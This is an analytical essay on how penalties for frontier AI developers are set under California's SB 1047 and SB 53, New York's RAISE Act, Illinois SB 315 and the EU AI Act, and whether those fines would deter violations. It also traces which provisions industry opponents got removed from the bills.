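SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one. That cost would have been based on average market prices rather than what the developer actually paid, so a company that owned its chips would have had the same maximum as one that rented them. If training took 50 million chip-hours at an average price of $2 an hour, the compute cost would be $100 million, and the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

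Developers rarely publish their training costs, but outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated in 2025 that xAI's model Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. Epoch did not follow the bill's pricing rule exactly, so its figure gives only a rough idea of the penalty.

| Training run | Compute cost | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
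| Smallest covered model trained from scratch | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Grok 4, on Epoch's estimate | $490 million | $49 million | $147 million |
| A billion-dollar run | $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

These are maximums, and a judge could order much less. After August 2024 the violation also had to cause harm or create an imminent risk. But penalties could add up, because the text allowed up to 30 percent for "any subsequent violation" and set no overall limit for developers. Penalties for four violations could equal the full cost of training the model (10 + 30 + 30 + 30 percent). The text did not define "subsequent", so it is unclear whether a second violation in the same lawsuit would count, or only one that came after a judgment.

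### What the base leaves out

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the base for the penalty as the cost, "excluding labor, to develop the covered model". That would probably have included payments for data and the cost of experiments. The July 3 amendments narrowed the base to the cost of computing power.

The training cost used to set penalties never included salaries, which are a large part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch researchers found in 2024 that staff pay, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four well-known models. Experiments may cost even more. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, most of it not for the final training of models it released.

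Whether failed runs count is less clear. If a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the work before the crash arguably helped train the model. If the company abandons a run and starts again with a different design, the first attempt probably doesn't count, even if the engineers learned a lot from it.

The hardest case is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what worked. Developers do this after the original training. The penalty clause refers to computing power used "to train" the model, which naturally includes reinforcement learning, since it also changes the model's weights. But elsewhere the bill distinguishes "initial training" from "fine-tuning", which it defines as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to more data. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the original training and $50 million on reinforcement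 learning. There are three possible maximums for a first violation:

- $15 million, if both stages count as training one model
- $10 million, if only the original training counts
- $5 million, if the second stage counts as fine-tuning that created a new covered model with its own, smaller base

The first reading seems best, because the public receives one model and both stages shaped it.

 

When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as the original training. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the training cost would roughly halve the $49 million maximum penalty.

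Later drafters avoided the problem when they defined which models a law covers. The New York State Legislature's text of the amended RAISE Act counts computing power for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". Similar wording in SB 1047's penalty clause would have avoided the problem there too.

### Who would have to prove the cost

Under California's Evidence Code, a party normally has to prove the facts its claim depends on, so the attorney general would presumably have had to prove the training cost. SB 1047's test for whether a model was covered used the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The penalty clause left those words out, so the developer's estimate would not have bound the court.

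The company would still have had most of the evidence, because SB 1047 did not require developers to report their training costs. The attorney general would have needed internal records to count the chip-hours. The price per chip-hour could have been just as contentious, since cloud companies charge different rates for the same chip and large customers negotiate discounts. For a run of 100 million chip-hours, the maximum penalty would be $20 million at an average price of $2 per chip-hour and $40 million at $4. Some developers also design their own chips, which have no market price if nobody rents them out.

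### When computing gets cheaper

If the price of renting computing power halves, the maximum penalty for an identical training run also halves, and the model may fall outside the bill. A run that costs $120 million at one year's prices would then cost $60 million, below the $100 million threshold, although the model would be just as capable.

Developers have used cheaper computing to train much larger models. Andreessen Horowitz cited an Epoch estimate that the computing power used for training was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch researchers also found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $100 million to about $1.4 billion in three years, and the maximum penalty for a first violation would rise from $10 million to about $140 million.

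A maximum penalty tied to training cost could stay the same while a model became more dangerous, because developers can improve models in ways that don't raise that cost. For example, a company can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which costs money each time someone uses the model but adds nothing to the cost of training.

### Fine-tuned models, auditors and cloud operators

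The final text did not make clear whether the penalty for a developer that had only fine-tuned someone else's covered model would be based on the computing power used for fine-tuning alone or also on that used for the original training. Suppose a startup spends $20 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $500 million. The startup's maximum penalty for a first violation is $2 million if only the fine-tuning counts and $52 million if the original training counts too. The narrower reading is fairer, and it fits the definition, which describes such a model as one "created by fine-tuning" with a certain amount of computing power.

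The August text added the requirement that such fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz had complained, correctly, that the July text covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". But the change made little immediate difference, because fine-tuning also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, about $100 million for 10^26 operations, that would cost about $30 million, well above the new minimum.

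A company that fine-tuned a model below those thresholds was not a developer, and the original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives". The final text seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude the cheap modifications that are most common.

The fixed fines for auditors and operators of large computing clusters were up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. The wording of the $50,000 limit mentions only the section on cluster operators, so the limit for an auditor's first violation is uncertain. The legislature did not explain in the bill why it used fixed amounts, but a percentage of training cost would have worked badly. An auditor has no training cost of its own. A cluster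 operator could break the law before any model existed, by failing to check a customer's identity, and a percentage would have tied its fine to what the customer later spent on training.

### Is training cost a fair measure?

The main argument for a percentage is that the maximum penalty rises with training costs. A fixed maximum of $10 million is 10% of the compute cost of a $100 million model but only 1% for a $1 billion model. Larger models also tend to be more capable, so a violation involving one may put more people at risk. A company that can afford a billion-dollar training run can usually also afford a larger penalty.

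Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047 let the attorney general "impose massive penalties". The penalties could be large, but only a court could impose them, as with shutdowns. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, though violations can number in the thousands. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a single violation involving a newly trained covered model was at least $10 million.

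The firm was mainly worried about startups. It wrote that even early-stage ones "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, and supported this by noting that many had raised more than that from investors. But a startup that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend it all on computing power for one model. The firm also listed three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained the three from scratch, with fewer than the 10^26 operations needed for the bill to cover a model trained that way.

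A footnote in the same letter has a better argument, which is that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing power. Training cost shows what a company has spent, which can be very different from what it has left. If a startup raises $150 million and spends $100 million on one model, a $10 million penalty takes a fifth of its remaining money. The same penalty would be negligible for Google if it trained the same model. The formula therefore matches a developer's means only roughly, and it is hardest on a company that has spent most of its money on one model.

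Training cost is also a poor measure of harm. Under the final text, the maximum penalty for a violation that led to one injury was $100 million if the model cost $1 billion to train, but only $10 million for a violation that led to a thousand deaths if the model cost $100 million. Supporters might answer that the attorney general could also seek damages, which do depend on the harm. This is a good answer for the thousand deaths, but it does not explain why the single injury should carry such a high maximum.

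The penalty clause also did not require judges to consider how serious the violation was, though they would probably have done so anyway. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005), the California Supreme Court considered whether a penalty of about $14.8 million for giving away cigarettes was unconstitutionally excessive. It told courts to weigh the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes and the defendant's ability to pay. A developer could have used the same test to challenge a $100 million penalty for a minor injury. Still, the bill could easily have included a rule about seriousness, and New York later adopted one.

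### New York's percentages

The RAISE Act originally set penalties as a percentage of compute costs. Bores introduced it in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, three weeks before the Senate version. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) reported penalties of up to 5 percent of total compute costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. The New York State Legislature's text from March 2025 confirms both rates.

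New York's rates were half of California's, but they applied to the combined compute cost of all the developer's frontier models. Suppose a developer has trained three models, for $100 million, $400 million and $1 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation would be 5 percent of $1.5 billion, or $75 million, whichever model was involved in the violation. California's would be $10 million, $40 million or $100 million, depending on the model. New York's maximum was higher unless that model accounted for at least half of the total. The total could only grow, since the text did not remove old models from it. The penalty did not require harm, so the developer could in theory have owed $75 million for failing to publish a document.

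New York established the cost more simply. Developers had to report their updated total to the attorney general every year, and the penalty was based on the figure "as reported by the large developer". This avoided disputes over chip-hours, but if a developer had never filed a report, there was no reported figure from which to calculate its penalty.

The next version, which BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) dates to June 3, dropped the percentages. The New York State Legislature's text of that version sets maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million instead, and no longer requires the annual cost report.

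The new amounts equal the old percentages for a developer with total compute costs of $200 million, since 5 percent of that is $10 million and 15 percent is $30 million. The change therefore lowered the maximum penalties for developers that had spent more than that, most of all for the largest, and raised them for those that had spent less. The maximum for a first violation fell from $100 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $2 billion, but doubled from about $5 million for one that had spent just over $100 million, the least that the bill covered.

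The sponsors do not appear to have explained the change publicly. Three weeks earlier, the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, the R Street Institute and other groups had criticized the percentages in a letter to legislative leaders, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They wrote that tying fines to compute spending and headcount "penalizes the very resources that drive AI research and development".

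The letter was wrong about headcount. The bill allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against, regardless of how many people it employed. The point about computing power is arithmetically correct but weak. Under the 5 percent rule, another $100 million of training would raise the maximum penalty by $5 million. If a developer thought it had a 2 percent chance of paying the maximum, the extra training would add $100,000 to its expected penalties, or 0.1 percent of the cost of that training. The groups could reply that the bill's vague duties made the chance of a violation hard to estimate, but that is a reason to clarify the duties.

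The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced the drafters, but the letter gave more space to the annual audits, which the June 3 version kept. The drafters may also have wanted a figure that nobody could dispute in court. The changes did not end the industry's opposition. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) attacked the amended bill on June 9.

The version that both houses passed, which the New York State Senate publishes, kept the dollar amounts and required courts to set penalties "based on severity of the violation". It also limited "compute cost" to the "final training run", but by then the term affected only which developers the bill covered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, noted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that its fines would not grow even if an incident cost billions of dollars. Fines based on the original percentages would not have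 grown with the harm either.

### The European Union's share of revenue

The European Union also uses a percentage, but of revenue. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. Unlike California's attorney general, it sets the fine itself, though the company can challenge it in court.

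The European maximum, 3% of annual revenue, is higher than SB 1047's maximum for a first violation, 10% of training cost, when a company's revenue is more than about 3.3 times the cost of training the model. Any large, established company meets that condition. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its European maximum would be about $10.5 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would be $50 million for a model that cost $500 million to train.

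Revenue is easier to prove than training cost, because companies already report it in audited accounts, and it does not fall when chips get cheaper. But it includes income unrelated to AI, such as Google's advertising sales, and it misses companies that train large models before selling anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Safe Superintelligence as a likely example of a developer that a law based on compute spending would cover but a revenue test would not. If a company without revenue trained a $1 billion model, its maximum penalty would be €15 million under the European rules and $100 million under SB 1047.

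The European duties for these models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must also send a company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, so the first cases are likely to take some time.

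## Fixed maximum fines and whether they deter

A developer that violates SB 53 can owe California up to $1 million per violation, whether its model cost $100 million or $1 billion to train. New York's RAISE Act has the same flat cap for a first violation, and so does an Illinois law from July 2026. In the summer of 2025, the California and New York bills both had maximums of $10 million or more. Whether $1 million deters a developer depends on how courts count violations, how likely the state is to win a penalty, and how much the developer gains by breaking the rule.

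### How California arrived at $1 million

The July 8, 2025 draft of SB 53 set one maximum penalty for ordinary violations and another for "willful or reckless" ones, but left the amounts blank. In an analysis for a July 16 hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the amounts that Wiener had agreed to add. These amounts depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

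| | No material risk | Material risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Unknowing violation** | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| **Knowing violation** | $100,000 | $1 million, then $10 million for later ones |

A company that accidentally published a report late would have owed at most $10,000. The first time, it would have owed nothing if it published the report within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general.

These tiers no longer mentioned recklessness, which the blank draft had treated as seriously as willfulness. They therefore gave managers a reason not to check whether staff had run the promised tests. A company that never checked could have argued that its violation was unknowing. If that argument worked, the maximum fine was $100,000, even if the untested model was dangerous. If managers knew about the missing tests, the company could have owed up to $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat violation.

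Amendments on September 5 replaced the tiers with a single cap. The signed law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes the penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and limits it to $1 million per violation. The developer's state of mind no longer affects the maximum, though a judge could presumably treat a deliberate violation as more severe.

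The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million only for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change in September as that reduction, but the maximum stayed at $1 million for a first violation of that kind and rose for every other violation. For an accidental late report, it rose from $10,000 to $1 million, and the 30-day grace period disappeared.

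In a joint letter that the committee quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Their complaint about the maximum was reasonable, since the maximum for paperwork errors had been much lower under the July tiers. But a judge who has to consider severity is unlikely to order close to $1 million for a report that appeared a week late.

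### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have set the same caps for the smallest covered model trained from scratch, at 10 and 30 percent of $100 million. The June text of the RAISE Act also used $100 million as a threshold, so its drafters may have copied the amounts from SB 1047.

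New York's sponsors do not appear to have confirmed publicly that they copied SB 1047, and the numbers don't prove it. Their bill's original percentages, 5 and 15, were also in a ratio of one to three, so the drafters could have kept that ratio and chosen $10 million because it is a round number. If they did copy SB 1047, they took the lowest of its maximums and applied it to developers of every size.

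The March 2026 amendments cut both amounts by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the higher maximum for repeat violations as one of the remaining differences from California's law.

Illinois used New York's penalty amounts in Senate Bill 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its penalties "mirror New York's structure".

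Illinois can penalize a developer for failing to obtain a required independent audit, a requirement that starts in 2028. California and New York have no such penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists this violation along with the four kinds that all three states penalize. A flat cap may be a weak deterrent here, because a developer that expects an audit to uncover several violations might prefer to skip the audit and risk one penalty.

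| Version | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 tiers | $10,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $10 million |
| SB 53, signed September 2025 | $1 million | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | $1 million | $3 million |

Once all three laws are fully in force, a single false statement on a company's website could violate each of them. The company could owe a total of up to $3 million for its first false statement and up to $7 million for another.

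### One violation or many

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model without the required transparency report, and people use the model for 180 days before anyone notices. In California, the maximum fine is $1 million if that counts as one violation and $180 million if each day counts as a new one. In New York, the maximum would be $1 million or $538 million, counting the first day at $1 million and the other 179 at $3 million each.

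Neither SB 53's penalty clause nor the one in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act has a rule about this. The law firms' summaries of the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law do not mention one either.

The missing report probably counts as one violation, because a developer has to publish it before or when it releases the model, so the violation is complete on the release date. When California's legislators want to count days, they usually write that into the law. Under *Food and Agricultural Code section 55122* (Public.Law), each day of a grossly negligent or willful violation may count separately, for up to 10 days. Under the state's carpet-recycling law, *Public Resources Code section 42978* (Public.Law), a violator can owe $10,000 a day, or $25,000 a day if the violation is intentional, knowing or negligent. At the higher rate, the total could reach $1 million after 40 days.

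New York's law supports the same reading. Morrison Foerster explains that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer operates without its ownership statement. The drafters specified a daily penalty for a missing ownership statement but not for a missing safety report. The ownership penalty would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

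The attorney general could reply that a company "fails to publish" a report every day the report is missing, and that SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally. This argument is weaker, but a court might accept it.

Violations are easier to count when each involves a separate document. Large developers normally have to send California a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. A company that sends none for a year has missed four and could owe up to $4 million.

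Violations are hardest to count when a developer breaks its own promises. Suppose a developer promises in its safety protocol to run five tests before each release, then skips all five for two models. A court could find one violation for failing to follow the protocol, two for the two releases, or ten for the ten missing tests. The maximum fine in California would then be $1 million, $2 million or $10 million. A developer that had promised only "appropriate testing" could more easily argue that it had broken a single promise, so this is another way a specific protocol increases legal risk.

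Courts in New York and Illinois may also have to decide what counts as a "subsequent" violation, which SB 1047 left open. Depending on the answer, the maximum fine for the second missing test in a single lawsuit would be $1 million or $3 million.

### How California courts count under other laws

California's courts have counted violations for decades under the state's consumer-protection laws, which set a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), the attorney general had sued a door-to-door encyclopedia seller. The California Supreme Court decided to count one violation for each person who heard false claims, no matter how many false claims that person heard.

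Violations are harder to count for advertisements because nobody knows exactly who saw them. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a California appeals court treated publishing a misleading advertisement as at least one violation and allowed additional violations for people who read the advertisement or responded to it.

These totals can be very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250, half the maximum, for each of more than 200,000 violations.

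The same approach could apply to false statements about AI safety, since a court can estimate how many people read a blog post. But at SB 53's rate, the maximum for a post with 1,000 readers would be an absurd $1 billion. A judge would probably count the post as one violation or order a small amount for each reader. The approach is even less useful for a missing report, because nobody in particular was deceived.

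The state constitution also limits daily penalties. In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities faced a mandatory penalty of $100 a day, which reached $17,300 after 173 days. The California Supreme Court held the penalty unconstitutional in the circumstances, partly because the daily amount was the same however serious the landlord's conduct was. A judge under SB 53 can choose a smaller amount, so daily counting would not automatically be unconstitutional. But the case gives a developer a good argument against a $180 million penalty for one missing report.

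Because of how violations are counted, the older consumer-protection law may be more useful than SB 53 against a misleading statement. At $2,500 per violation, penalties reach $1 million at 400 violations, and popular AI products have many millions of users. The attorney general would still have to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker proposed a simple way to think about deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If a company cares only about its average profit, a fine deters it when:

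*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of having to pay the fine, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer has promised in its safety protocol to spend a week testing each model for dangerous biological capabilities. Its new model is otherwise ready and should earn $1 billion in profit over the next year, before a better one replaces it on a fixed date. Delaying the release for the tests would cost one week of profit, or about $19 million. If the developer skips them, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the attorney general finds out, sues and wins.

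The expected penalty under SB 53 is then 0.10 × $1 million, or $100,000. The company gains about 190 times as much by skipping the tests. Even if the company were certain to pay the $1 million, it would come out about $18 million ahead.

| Maximum for one violation | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| RAISE Act, June 2025, first violation: $10 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
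| RAISE Act, June 2025, later violation: $30 million | 64% |
| SB 1047, July 2024, first violation, $1 billion training run: $100 million | 19% |

If the company had a 10 percent chance of paying, the fine would have to be above $190 million to deter it. None of the amounts in the table is that high, so fines alone would not have deterred this company under the original RAISE Act either. The original act also allowed injunctions, which could have cost the company much more.

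The example may exaggerate the gain. If the replacement model also arrives a week later, the company earns the same $1 billion slightly later instead of losing a week of profit. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, the delay would cost about $1.9 million, which is much less than $19 million but still more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

The capped fine is a better deterrent when a company gains less by breaking the law. A developer that expects $50 million in annual profit from a model would lose a little under $1 million by waiting a week, so a nearly certain fine of $1 million could deter it. If a company could save $50,000 by not writing a transparency report, the maximum fine would deter it as long as the chance of paying was above 5 percent. Anyone can see that a public report is missing, so the chance of discovery is high. SB 53's fine is therefore probably large enough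 to make companies publish documents, but too small to make a leading developer delay a valuable release.

Becker's formula leaves out that many managers follow the law because they think they should, or because they don't want to explain a violation to their employees. It also leaves out that a developer might worry a court will count ten violations instead of one. But a small fine can make a violation feel like a purchase. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) by introducing fines for parents who collected their children late from daycare centers in Haifa. Late pickups increased and remained common after the fines ended. This is only weak evidence about AI developers, which are corporations with legal departments.

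The low cap may also make a lawsuit less likely. A Senate floor analysis from September 2025 reports that California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads, expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for SB 53, and said it could not do the work without additional funding. This estimate seems to come from an earlier draft, because it includes reviewing incident reports, which the final bill assigned to another agency. Even so, a technical case about safety testing against a well-funded developer could cost the state more than $1 million, and an attorney general with limited staff might reasonably choose a case with more at stake.

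### Compared with revenue

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum is 0.6 percent. For a person earning $80,000 a year, 0.2 percent would be $160.

The leading developers earn much more. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it took in $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Alphabet, with revenue of just over $400 billion, took in $1 million in less than a minute and a half.

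Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford, because a developer with billions in revenue may still lose money. But a single $1 million fine would not put any large frontier developer in financial trouble. The cap also isn't adjusted for inflation or growth, so it matters less to these companies each year their revenue rises.

In 2025, California also set the maximum civil penalty for an antitrust violation at $1 million, but the antitrust law gives the state more ways to match the penalty to the violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* directs courts to consider the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted and how persistent it was. According to Gibson Dunn's *California State Legislature Approves Increased Penalties for Antitrust Violations*, the bill also allowed fines above the usual limits, up to the "pecuniary loss" that the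 violation caused.

Copying that last rule into SB 53 would not help before an accident, when there is no loss to measure. A maximum based on the developer's gain would work even then. In the earlier example, a court could take away the $19 million the company earned by skipping its tests. That would not be enough to deter the company if it expected to get caught only one time in ten, but it would be a large improvement on the $1 million maximum.

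### Publicity, investors and lawsuits

Supporters of a transparency law can reply that the fine matters less than the other consequences of a public violation. Customers might leave, investors might lose confidence, and government agencies might refuse to buy from the company. California's expert group, whose report the committee quoted in July 2025, argued that public disclosure would make failures "apparent" and could attract more scrutiny. But the group was describing a system in which outsiders also verified companies' disclosures, and the final version of SB 53 does not require audits.

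Pollution reporting provides some good evidence for this argument. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the first release of the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, even though their emissions were mostly legal. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell the most later reduced their emissions by more than others in their industries.

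*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, examined 585 companies that American regulators had accused of misreporting their finances. It estimated that the damage to a company's reputation was more than seven times as large as all its legal penalties combined. If AI developers faced similar losses, a $1 million fine would be a small part of the punishment.

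But a different study by Karpoff suggests that AI developers might not suffer large reputational losses. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so their reputations with investors suffered little additional damage. This is probably because fraud harms people who do business with the company, who then stop trusting it, while pollution mostly harms strangers.

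Many violations of SB 53 would be more like pollution. If a developer skips its tests for biological weapons, it endangers the general public, but the product works just as well for its customers. A false statement about cybersecurity might be different, because customers could worry about their own data. The state would be unwise to rely on customers to punish violations involving the catastrophic risks that SB 53 mainly addresses.

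Clinical trials show what can happen when a government does not impose its fines. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to publish their results, usually within a year. The maximum fine for not doing so is more than $10,000 a day. In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials and found that only 41 percent had reported on time and about 64 percent had reported at all. The government had not yet fined anyone, although anyone could see in the public register which results were missing.

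Most of these sponsors had less to lose than a famous AI company, and journalists watch AI companies closely. Companies also reported more reliably than universities and hospitals. Still, the study gives reason not to rely on publicity or on a large maximum fine that nobody expects to pay. A $1 million fine that the state regularly collected might well deter more violations than a $10 million fine it never collected.

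Private lawsuits could add to the cost of a violation. In California, someone who breaks a safety law can face a presumption of negligence if the violation causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A victim of an AI disaster could invoke this presumption after a breach of SB 53 if a court agreed that SB 53 was a safety law meant to prevent such injuries. Shareholders of a listed company could also sue if false statements about safety had inflated the share price. Both kinds of suit normally require a loss, so they add little to the state's power to act before anyone is harmed.

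Losing government contracts would often cost a violator more than the fine. But SB 53's penalty clause does not bar violators from selling to the state, so whether they lost contracts would depend on individual agencies.

### The reasons given for lower fines

In California, the committee's staff counted the reduction among the legislature's concessions to opponents. The trade groups argued that penalties should be "fair, targeted, and proportionate" and should apply mainly to material failures. That is a good reason to fine small mistakes less, as the July tiers already did, but it does not explain why the legislature lowered the maximum for a company that knowingly creates a danger more than once.

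New York's main public reason for changing the fines, as for the other amendments, was consistency with California. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* said the two states would have "largely converged" once the amendments passed. The National Law Review notes that Hochul signed the act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, but that timing alone does not show that the order affected the size of the fines.

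Consistency is a stronger reason for matching duties than for matching fines. If two states require the same safety protocol, a company can write one document for both, but setting equal fines for violations saves it no further work. A developer might still prefer equal fines, because a state with much higher ones would have more influence over how companies interpret the shared rules. But New York accepted part of that difference, since its maximum for repeat violations is still three times California's.

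## Which provisions opponents defeated, and how

Opponents got the perjury clause removed from SB 1047 and stopped the bill's main penalty from applying before harm or imminent risk. In 2025 California cut the largest fine in SB 53 by 90 percent and dropped the bill's audits, and New York agreed to drop the RAISE Act's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The drafts show when each clause was removed but not who was responsible, and legislators rarely say who persuaded them.

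The table shows how strong the evidence is linking each change to opponents. A link is "documented" if someone who took part in the change, or the committee handling the bill, connected the change to opponents or to a particular request. It is "probable" if the change closely matches a specific request, and "inferred" if only the timing or somebody's interests suggest a connection.

| Provision | Change | Stage | Who had objected | Link |
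|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: certification before training | Removed | Assembly privacy committee, June 2024 | Signers of a coalition letter | Inferred |
| SB 1047: perjury | Removed | Assembly Appropriations Committee, August 2024 | Anthropic, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng | Documented |
| SB 1047: main penalty without harm | Limited to harm or imminent risk | Same | Anthropic | Documented, but the change went further than the request |
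| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division | Abolished | Same | Anthropic, signers of the coalition letter | Documented |
| SB 1047: express power to order deletion | Wording removed, injunctions otherwise widened | Same | Anthropic | Probable |
| SB 1047 as a whole, including the training-cost penalty | Vetoed | Governor, September 2024 | Trade groups, eight members of Congress | Probable on scope, inferred on enforcement |
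| SB 53: audits, top fine, wider incident reporting, stricter rule on false statements | Removed or narrowed | Amendments of September 5, 2025 | Opponents in general | Documented as concessions, but not to whom |
| RAISE Act: percentage penalties and audits | Removed | Legislature, June 2025 | Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, R Street Institute | Inferred |
| RAISE Act: release ban and higher fines | Ban removed, fines cut by 90 percent | Governor's amendments, agreed December 2025 | Governor Hochul | Documented for Hochul, inferred for industry |

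### The committee deal of August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee considers what bills would cost the state, and it can stop a bill without debate. On August 15, 2024, it dealt with 315 Senate bills at one hearing. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), shows the chair, Buffy Wicks, announcing that SB 1047 had passed with "author's amendments to change reporting and auditing requirements" and to narrow its plan for a public computing cluster. She did not mention perjury or penalties before moving to the next bill.

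"Author's amendments" are changes that the bill's author has accepted, so formally Wiener narrowed his own bill. He may not have had much choice, since the committee held back dozens of other bills that day, which usually kills them for the year.

Wiener's press release on the amendments said that opponents had "misrepresented" the perjury provision and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. It described the limit on penalties before harm as "narrowing, but not eliminating" that kind of enforcement, but didn't say why Wiener had agreed to it. Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, said the limit was meant to avoid "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". Neither conceded that the critics had been right.

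Wiener's own account is the best evidence of Anthropic's influence. In Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*, he said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company and had addressed its core concerns and those of "many others in the industry". Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* attributed the change to enforcement before harm specifically to Anthropic. But it wrongly reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, when the attorney general could still seek injunctions.

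The final text limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked, and the wording of the company's letter may have contributed. The letter's summary limited pre-harm enforcement to "honesty and transparency", meaning that companies publish a protocol and tell the truth about following it (Anthropic, 2024). Only the letter's detailed list extended enforcement to companies that fail to implement their protocol. Someone drafting from the summary could have missed that addition, although even the summary would have kept more enforcement against false statements than the final text did.

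Money probably mattered too. Wicks opened the hearing by warning that the state's budget was tight, and Pluribus News noted that abolishing the Frontier Model Division would likely make the bill cheaper. Budget pressure is a better explanation for the loss of the new agency than for the loss of the perjury clause, which would have cost the state very little.

### Who remained opposed

The amendments won over few declared opponents. When Newsom vetoed the bill six weeks later, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) still listed Google, Meta and OpenAI against it, with Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously in favor. OpenAI argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position, though it too preferred federal legislation.

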